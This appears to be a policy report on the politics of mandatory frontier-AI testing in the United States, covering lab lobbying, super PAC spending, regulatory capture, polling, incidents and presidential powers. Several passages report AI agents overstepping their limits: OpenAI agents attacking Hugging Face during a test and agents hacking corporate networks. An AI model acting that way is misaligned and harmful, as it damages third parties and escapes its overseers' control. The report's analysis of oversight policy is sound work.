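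Anthropic has moved further toward supporting mandatory testing. In June 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked only for a federal transparency standard requiring developers to disclose how they test their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that political institutions were moving far too slowly for a technology that had gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He now wanted mandatory third-party testing and an agency able to block or withdraw a model, comparing this to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

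In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he asked the whole industry to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. He called for evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually talks with other governments, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Rivals would have looked bad if they had stayed silent. Within 48 hours, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Within 72 hours, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

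On November 30 Amodei followed this with five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or public release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Olson would predict that a company's voluntary wait would be shorter than the one it proposes for everyone, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

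Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI review new models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* also lists Microsoft, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024. These companies therefore accept government testing in practice, but they can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and a chief executive's praise for an essay is not a promise to support a law. Meta has funded the opposing side of a related dispute by setting up its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

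### Support in principle and positions on bills

A company that says it favours mandatory testing may still oppose every bill that would require it. How it acts when a specific bill is up for a vote, and how early it acts, are better evidence of what it wants.

OpenAI endorsed four California bills only after the legislature had passed them, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two on independent assessment and auditing the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The endorsement may have made signing easier, but it came too late to help the bills through committee. OpenAI's support for state action also has limits. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company asked states to keep to the model shared by California, New York and Illinois, and warned of "chaos at the state level".

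A top OpenAI executive has endorsed the third-party reviews in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is more significant than a general call for regulation because it supports a specific provision. OpenAI could still contest the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, which its own blueprint would not grant.

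Anthropic's positions also differ between documents. Under the draft bill it circulated in October, only a judge could halt a model. The principles in Amodei's November essay would let the authorities halt training and internal use under a defined procedure, which sounds considerably stronger. The essay may show the position the company is moving toward, or it may be an opening position for negotiation. Legislators could find out by asking the company's lobbyists which text to introduce.

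Trade associations let companies oppose a bill without doing so in their own names. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants a single national standard, and in May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, which he signed. In July, Representative Lori Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organisations, but CCIA was not one of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its absence does not prove that it opposed the bill, but the federal floor that Trahan has since outlined removes much of what CCIA wanted.

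CCIA has also given legislators an estimate, by its chief economist, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one assumption. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it doesn't show what testing a few frontier models would cost.

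### Meetings and drafts

OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Dean Ball, who had attacked the stricter Hawley-Blumenthal bill as a veto point, called OpenAI's plan reasonable because testing by a civilian agency was less likely to turn into licensing. His response suggests that some people who oppose giving the government approval power will accept mandatory testing.

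Supplying a draft is an easy way to influence a law, since congressional staff are short of time and a finished text saves them weeks. Similar wording shows that a proposal is in circulation, but it seldom shows who introduced it. For example, Anthropic's June framework (2026) sets out when developers should report a deceptive model, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, contains much the same clause. Both probably took it from California's 2025 frontier law, which already had nearly identical wording, so the similarity does not show that Anthropic wrote the Act's clause.

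Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they took. Two companies that asked for opposite amendments can therefore report the same bill and the same spending.

### The super PACs

Investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the network's separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates, and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements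 without naming its donors.

Leading the Future (2025) says it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". Many supporters of mandatory testing want the same, and the phrase doesn't specify who would test what. In practice, the group has favoured light federal rules and opposed various state rules.

Its main opponent is Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to back candidates who want to regulate AI. One part of it, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Olson's argument implies that the public will struggle to organise in favour of testing. Here, a company that the law would regulate has paid for much of the organising, and this funding is also the supporters'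 greatest political weakness.

Public First put more than $63 million into the 2026 midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher win rate mostly reflects its choice of races. It backed many candidates in safe seats, and most of those it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites a WIRED report. Both networks campaigned mostly in the primaries, where few people vote and an unknown candidate gains most from advertising.

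The June Democratic primary in Manhattan attracted the most attention of any contest. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so his defeat is poor evidence that money decides such races, though people on both sides took it as a warning to legislators. Two others who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. That help included $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

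Leading the Future also supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his June primary, as a "proven legislative champion" on AI, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The next month he and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Public First backed Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Neither group's spending lines up consistently with support for or opposition to testing, so a sponsor could look for votes among candidates backed by either group.

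Donations did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, says he wants federal guardrails. In South Carolina, committees linked to the network spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on a Republican senator who lost. The spending may have had more effect on legislators whom nobody attacked, but this is nearly impossible to measure because election results don't show when a member decides not to sponsor a testing bill.

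The Bores race also caused trouble inside OpenAI. Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after employees objected strongly. He had already given the same amount earlier in the year. Employees evidently have leverage that rival lobbyists lack, because frontier labs compete hard for staff. Their objections also exposed the awkward fact that Brockman was helping to fund opponents of strict regulation while OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules.

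### Do the leading developers want testing because it burdens rivals?

The accusation dates back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would revive claims that he wanted strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Such claims did follow, including in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies while established ones could afford to comply.

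The leading developers do not seem to want testing mainly to burden start-ups. If they did, they would be asking for low thresholds, but they are asking for high ones, such as Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds. They would also be united, since all of them would gain, but Meta has funded a campaign against state rules and Brockman has funded one for light federal rules.

The accusation is stronger for foreign rivals. The Decoder notes that mandatory reviews could restrict cheap Chinese open-weight models or shut them out of the American market. OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated systems in government would partly have this effect, since a Chinese developer might be unable or unwilling to submit its model. OpenAI says it opposes using safety rules against open models, but a rule can exclude some of them without mentioning them.

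The charge is most plausible when applied to the leaders' rivalry with one another. Racing is expensive, and companies that agree to slow down together can all spend less without falling behind one another. Such an agreement would be risky under ordinary antitrust law, and Amodei's September essay asked for a waiver. His waiting period could therefore suit the leading labs even if it never applied to a start-up. But it could also hurt the leader if it had to wait 90 days while a less advanced competitor carried on. The result depends on whether the wait applies to every model above a fixed level of capability or only to one that advances the frontier.

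Anthropic has also asked for things that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. Amodei wants federal law to leave room for stricter state rules in most areas, and neither he nor Anthropic's June framework would give companies immunity for complying. These positions expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and regulators. A plan to burden competitors does not alone explain them, though they may still be partly self-interested, since a reputation for safety is worth money to the company.

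### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough control over its regulation that the rules serve the industry at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper, finds that the risk of capture is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Officials who know they lack expertise ask people who have it, many of whom work for the companies.

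*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals over others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy. The interviews cannot show how often these outcomes occur, but the experts' concern fits the current proposals better than the more common complaint that captured regulators will be too strict with newcomers. OpenAI's plan favours the companies it would regulate, since it allows release by default and includes no power to block it.

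Companies can also weaken a law by complying with it only on paper. Zvi observes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another for its own decisions, and he expects that a developer determined to game a risk report could do so. He adds that the labs have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Labs will raise the same objection when Congress writes rules on access, and it will be hard to dismiss because leaked secrets would help competitors.

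There is also evidence against capture. Industry groups lost in Connecticut, and some of the candidates they opposed are about to enter Congress. The risk of capture bears on how to design a regulator as much as on whether to have one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, cites that risk to argue against a central AI regulator, but adds that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules rather than seeking new ones. Keeping the present rules would therefore not remove the companies' influence.

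Support from the leading labs helps a bill's sponsors because it reassures members who fear damaging an important industry and makes it hard to claim that testing is impossible. But it also lets conservatives call the bill a cartel and progressives call it too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded to Amodei's November principles by saying that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do it. A sponsor needs some votes from both conservatives and progressives. High thresholds answer part of the conservative objection. A real power to stop a release answers part of the progressive one, though the sponsor would probably then lose OpenAI's wholehearted support.

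### The evaluators' own ties

Independent evaluators can have conflicts of interest too, which makes them a weaker answer to distrust of the labs. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written some time before the current bills, Leicht argued that the donors who fund many prominent evaluation groups also fund policy organisations that campaign for evaluations. Those organisations are in effect lobbying for their sister groups' income. His example was Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft a California safety bill while he was involved in a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thought it had already cost the bill support.

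Leicht predicted that opponents would link advocates to evaluators, and they have. The American Conservative says that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes much further, claiming that Anthropic and its associates control all the institutions that regulation would rely on. Neither article shows that these ties changed a test result, and a shared donor falls far short of control. Even so, the ties alone may be enough for a senator looking for a reason to vote no.

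Leicht also worried about how evaluators present their results. Alarming findings get attention, and they can help a developer by advertising how capable its model is. If the developer then releases the model and nothing terrible happens, opponents can accuse the evaluators of raising a false alarm. He wanted evaluations to end in a clear recommendation about release, so that people could later check who had been right. Few evaluators would enjoy keeping such a record, but it would give people a reason to trust them regardless of who their allies are.

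His main remedy was to separate testing from campaigning. Evaluation companies would sell a service, and governments or civil-society groups with no stake in the business would decide when to buy it. Anthropic's framework suggests reducing conflicts of interest through measures such as disclosure of financial interests, waiting periods before evaluators take jobs in the industry, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators to developers. It also suggests paying for the work from a common industry fund, which would stop any one developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator, though critics could still say that the industry was paying for its own inspection.

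## How public opinion, incidents and elections change the pressure to act

Most Americans tell pollsters that developers should have to safety-test powerful AI models before releasing them. The pollsters have varied interests. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and the Institute for Family Studies, a group concerned with children and families, published *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*. Verasight, a commercial polling firm, produced *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The University of Maryland ran the survey behind the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which ran from April 25 to May 5, 2025,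 according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026).

| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | April–May 2025, US adults | Who should run safety tests before AI systems are released? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Program for Public Consultation | July 30–August 7, 2025, 1,202 adults | Favour or oppose requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a test before general use? | 79% favour, 20% oppose |
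| Institute for Family Studies | May 7, 2026, 1,000 Americans | Support or oppose the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety? | 82% support, 4% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% support, 13% oppose |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026, 1,690 adults | Support or oppose requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | 89% support, 11% oppose |

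The 18-point gap between the two June surveys is probably due more to the answer options than to the policy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16 per cent of respondents were undecided, whereas Verasight's supporters and opponents add up to 100 per cent. Excluding the undecided raises the AI Policy Institute's figure from 71 per cent to 85 per cent (71 ÷ 84).

Support also depends on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. On a question close to the choice now before Congress, voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. This support predates the incidents of 2026. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates,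 new poll finds* reports an AI Policy Institute survey from January 2025 in which 73 per cent of 1,228 respondents backed mandatory safety measures combined with approval by a government board before release.

The Maryland respondents had to think hardest, because they read five arguments on each side before answering. Majorities found every argument against testing convincing, including the claim that companies would pass the cost on to consumers, but they found the arguments for it more convincing. Support had barely moved from 81 per cent the year before, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of that support was lukewarm, with 15 per cent rating the proposal "just tolerable". The proposal also concerned AI that decides on loans, jobs and benefits, and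 someone may want those systems tested without having any view on whether a frontier model can help an attacker.

People agree much less about who should be in charge. Gallup's respondents could apparently choose more than one tester, and far more chose independent experts than the government. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent chose state governments and 24 per cent chose Congress. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), a Pew survey found that 67 per cent do not trust the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent do not trust companies. These results suggest that bills using independent evaluators would have more public support than bills relying on a government agency alone, although 80 per cent of Verasight's respondents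 would let the federal government block a risky release.

### When the question names a cost, a rival or a sponsor

Support for safety rules remains high when pollsters mention slower development. Gallup found that 80 per cent favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. A later Quinnipiac poll found that 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this caused delays, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. But slower development is hardly a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast, and 64 per cent of Americans do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Asking about a higher electricity bill or the loss of a useful product would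 be a harder test of support.

Polls suggest that most Americans put AI safety ahead of beating China, although most also think the competition matters. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent said that competing with China on AI was important, but 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying in front. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a similar result from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In that poll, 73 per cent chose safe development and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the world. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans in the survey supported regulation than opposed it.

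An older survey by America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of Chinese leadership could soften support for restrictions, although only a minority favoured rapid development. The industry has also obtained more favourable results by asking different questions. In a June 2025 poll commissioned by the lobby group TechNet, most voters worried about China overtaking the United States and preferred a national framework to state rules, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). People with those views can still want strict national rules, and state rules in the meantime. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them do so until Congress acts.

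Naming a politician seems to shift support by a few points. When the Institute for Family Studies described vetting as a White House proposal, 90 per cent of Trump voters and 79 per cent of Harris voters backed it. The gap disappeared when it asked about evaluating AI for national security or family well-being without mentioning the White House. Those questions also differed in other ways, so mentioning the White House may not explain the whole gap. Verasight (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on a plan to make AI firms transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support fell from 69 to 64 per cent when the question linked the plan to Senator Bernie Sanders.

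In Verasight's survey, 43 per cent said the industry designs its regulatory proposals mainly to benefit itself, and only 9 per cent said it mainly wants to protect the public. OpenAI's endorsement may therefore help a testing bill with legislators but hurt it with voters.

### Why large majorities can leave legislators unmoved

Polls like these measure support but not salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. Legislators have to care about both. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and split over testing as respondents did in the AI Policy Institute's survey, with 71 per cent for it and 13 per cent against. If one in a hundred on each side lets the issue decide their vote, a member who opposes testing loses 2,130 votes and gains 390. That net loss of 1,740 is about 0.6 per cent of the vote, which a member with a safe seat can ignore. If one in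 ten lets the issue decide, the net loss is 17,400, or almost 6 per cent, and many members would have to reconsider.

Voters may tell a pollster that an issue is urgent without basing their vote on it. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of 1,002 registered voters polled in May 2026 called regulating AI extremely or very urgent. The question did not make them choose between AI and grocery prices, as they in effect must when voting for Congress.

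Voters also find it hard to punish a legislator over testing because they know little about the details. When Verasight asked whether Anthropic or the government was better placed to judge if a model was safe, 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A senator can vote against one testing bill, promise to support a better one, and expect few people to notice. Although 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of how Trump handles AI, few think either party would do better, so neither party has an obvious electoral reason to champion testing.

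Party leaders can prevent a vote on an issue that has broad support. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His members didn't have to vote against testing, so voters had no record to hold against them.

### Data centres in the November election

The data centres that run AI became a prominent political issue in 2026. In an NBC exit poll at the November midterms, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Crowell & Moring gives the same total of 56 per cent but describes the question as covering AI and data centres together. If so, the poll doesn't show how many of these voters had AI models in mind.

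Voters could name several major factors, and they worried more about the economy, the price of petrol, corruption and the state of democracy than about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. The 56 per cent figure therefore does not mean that most voters chose a candidate because of data centres.

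The local ballot measures are firmer evidence, because people voted directly on data centres. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ballotpedia's count for the whole year is 46 out of 47, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). Only Harwood, North Dakota, sided with developers, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), though that headline overstates the other results, since many of the measures only capped size or power use. Ohio had the most measures, and the margins there were large. In Perry, 87 per cent approved restrictions, and in Trenton 80 per cent voted to prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure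 fared in Ohio* (2026).

These measures dealt with electricity, land, size and the approval of building projects, not the testing of models, and WVXU found that Ohioans worried most about their bills. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked for reasons, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

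Congress could satisfy many of these voters without requiring tests of AI models. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would also protect household customers from the costs of supplying data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill dates from September, so the election can't be the only reason for it.

Opposition to data centres is still connected to views about AI. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good also tend to oppose a data centre in their community. The AI Policy Institute gave voters a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them without any AI rules, and 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and other standards, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent. This suggests that some opponents would accept data centres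 in exchange for regulation of AI. It doesn't show how much safety tests alone would change support, because the standards included worker retraining as well as protection against extreme risks.

The campaign also showed how quickly politicians act once they fear losing votes. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced a halt to new data-centre permits. He still lost to a Democrat who dismissed the halt as "in name only". Testing has produced nothing comparable. A data centre makes noise and may raise the bills of everyone nearby, but few people would notice whether a developer had tested its latest model.

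### Policy windows and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly take up subjects they have neglected for years. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should solve, often after a crisis or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, usually long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and the strength of organised groups.

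A policy window is a short period in which advocates can bring together a problem, a proposal and favorable politics. A disaster or an election can open one. Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem arises. Without a proposal, attention fades before anyone has agreed on what to do. If the politics are unfavorable, even a good proposal for an obvious problem fails.

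In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to play it down. Birkland found that such events raise attention, but that the response depends heavily on the groups organised around the issue. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 helped end more than a decade of deadlock over oil-spill liability, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, by contrast, two entrenched camps fought over whether the accident proved that reactors were dangerous or that their safety systems worked.

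### The summer of 2026

The July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that agents might do worse damage elsewhere. But the known victim was a technology company, and there were no injuries or physical damage to show on television. Neither company knew at first what had happened, and the public learned of OpenAI's part only when OpenAI disclosed it.

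Policy proposals were already available. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had a draft from June and introduced the bill on July 23, the same day as the bill on emergency shutdown powers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on September 3. On September 9, Gottheimer and Lawler cited the attack when they announced a bill on standards for controlling AI agents.

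More alarming news kept the subject in public view. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* recounts reports of AI agents "running amok" and hacking into corporate networks. These reports made it harder to treat the July attack as a freak accident. Then a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". His resignation gave reporters a person to write about and a much larger danger than stolen data, though it revealed no new failure. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Amodei called for a slower pace soon afterwards, and 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about his call.

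By mid-September Congress had a problem and several proposals, but political conditions didn't favor action. Trump had dismissed the warnings, and Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15. The House had only that week left before its election recess. Members had introduced or promised many bills, but none had enough support to advance.

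The incidents appear to have changed what legislators talked about more than what voters thought. In October, 62 per cent of voters said AI could get out of control and threaten humanity, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Public opinion had soured earlier. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac's later poll, taken after the summer, found 53 per cent. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that Bentley University and Gallup, asking a similar question, found a rise from 31 per cent in 2025 to nearly 40 per cent in 2026.

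### Would a serious incident make a mandate pass?

In the summer of 2026, a major developer's agents attacked another company and the press covered it widely, but Congress had still passed no testing law by the end of November. This is evidence against the view, often held by both advocates and opponents of testing, that Congress will act after a bad enough incident. Four months is a short time, though, and if Congress took as long as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a law would arrive in December 2027. The election has also changed political conditions, because Democrats will control both chambers from January, although Trump can still veto their bills. An incident that killed people, like the disasters that partly led to drug regulation, would put far more pressure on him and on Republican leaders than this one did.

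An incident builds the most support for a testing law when people believe a test would have prevented it. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, so a rule that only required more evaluations before release could create more chances for a similar attack. The incident is a better argument for rules on how developers contain models during testing, and perhaps for outside supervision of the most dangerous tests.

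Legislators can respond to an incident with measures other than testing. WLRN describes in detail four bills that it connects with the summer's alarm, and only the FRONTIER Act centres on audits and assessments. The others would require an off switch, create guidelines for AI agents, or ban superintelligence. Crowell & Moring lists two more bills, one from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy and one from Trahan, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. A serious incident could therefore lead to a law on liability or shutdown and leave evaluations voluntary. Such a law could even weaken the case for a testing mandate if legislators felt they had now dealt with AI.

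Party loyalty may shape how people interpret the next incident. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 72 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats supported mandatory testing. By October, 80 per cent of Democrats but only 61 per cent of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted stricter government regulation of AI. The questions differ, so the results do not prove that the parties have moved apart. Still, a president who calls the danger a hoax gives his supporters a reason to treat the next incident as exaggerated, and Democrats who campaigned against data centres may make AI regulation look like their party's project. In May, 90 per cent of Trump voters supported vetting when they heard that it was the White House's idea, which suggests that the White House could reverse much of this by backing a mandate.

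Public attention also fades. The economist Anthony Downs described the usual pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). The public becomes alarmed about a problem, demands a solution, learns what it would cost, and gradually loses interest while the problem remains. Advocates of testing have an advantage because AI is constantly in the news. But people may get used to repeated incidents, especially if each one ends without visible harm. Fading attention remains a danger after a law has passed, because developers will still follow the testing agency's yearly budget when hardly anyone else does.

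If a catastrophe pushed Congress to act within days, its members would probably use whatever text was already available. Flaws that a committee might have found in a normal year, such as a release-by-default clause with no money for reviewers, would then become law. The law might also be too narrow. After a cyberattack, legislators would demand tests for hacking but might forget biological weapons, or they might cover only the kind of model that caused the attack. The law could instead be too broad if frightened members voted for a ban that most voters don't want. In an AI Policy Institute poll, voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21.

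## What a president and federal agencies can require without a new law

The White House began to act on AI testing before the summer's incidents. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers for early access to their models, forced one company to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks, and persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. It did all this under existing law, but none of these actions made evaluations mandatory.

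An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. Trump could order the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, as Edwards reports in *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws* (2026), because the attorney general works for him. To make a private company such as OpenAI submit a model for testing, he would need a statute that already gives him that power, and Congress wrote the available statutes for other purposes.

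| Tool | Could it compel an evaluation? | How could a successor undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | It can compel reports of test results; using it to compel the test is legally doubtful | By rescinding the order |
| Procurement conditions | Only for developers that want to sell to the government | By changing the contract terms |
| Export controls | Not directly, but officials can withhold a licence until they are satisfied | By letter |
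| Consumer-protection enforcement | Only through a settlement or order against a particular company | By having the commission reopen the case |
| Voluntary agreements | No | By closing the programme; developers can also leave |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it in an executive order on AI in October 2023. Developers of especially large models had to tell the government how they trained and protected those models and share the results of their safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). The order did not set a standard that models had to meet or give anyone the power to stop a release. Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office in January 2025, which ended the reporting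 requirement.

Biden relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which covers gathering information from industry. Title I is much stronger, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). It lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and control how companies distribute goods and services. The power to prioritise orders is an awkward basis for testing, because there are no other orders for a model that nobody can buy yet. Presidents have barely used the power over distribution since the Korean War, and courts are sceptical when officials claim vast authority from vague wording.

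In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) conclude that no part of the Act neatly covers compelling a developer to hand over a model. They were arguing for a voluntary scheme, so they could be expected to read the Act narrowly. But even on a generous reading, a president would be asking judges to apply a law about steel mills and tank factories to software testing.

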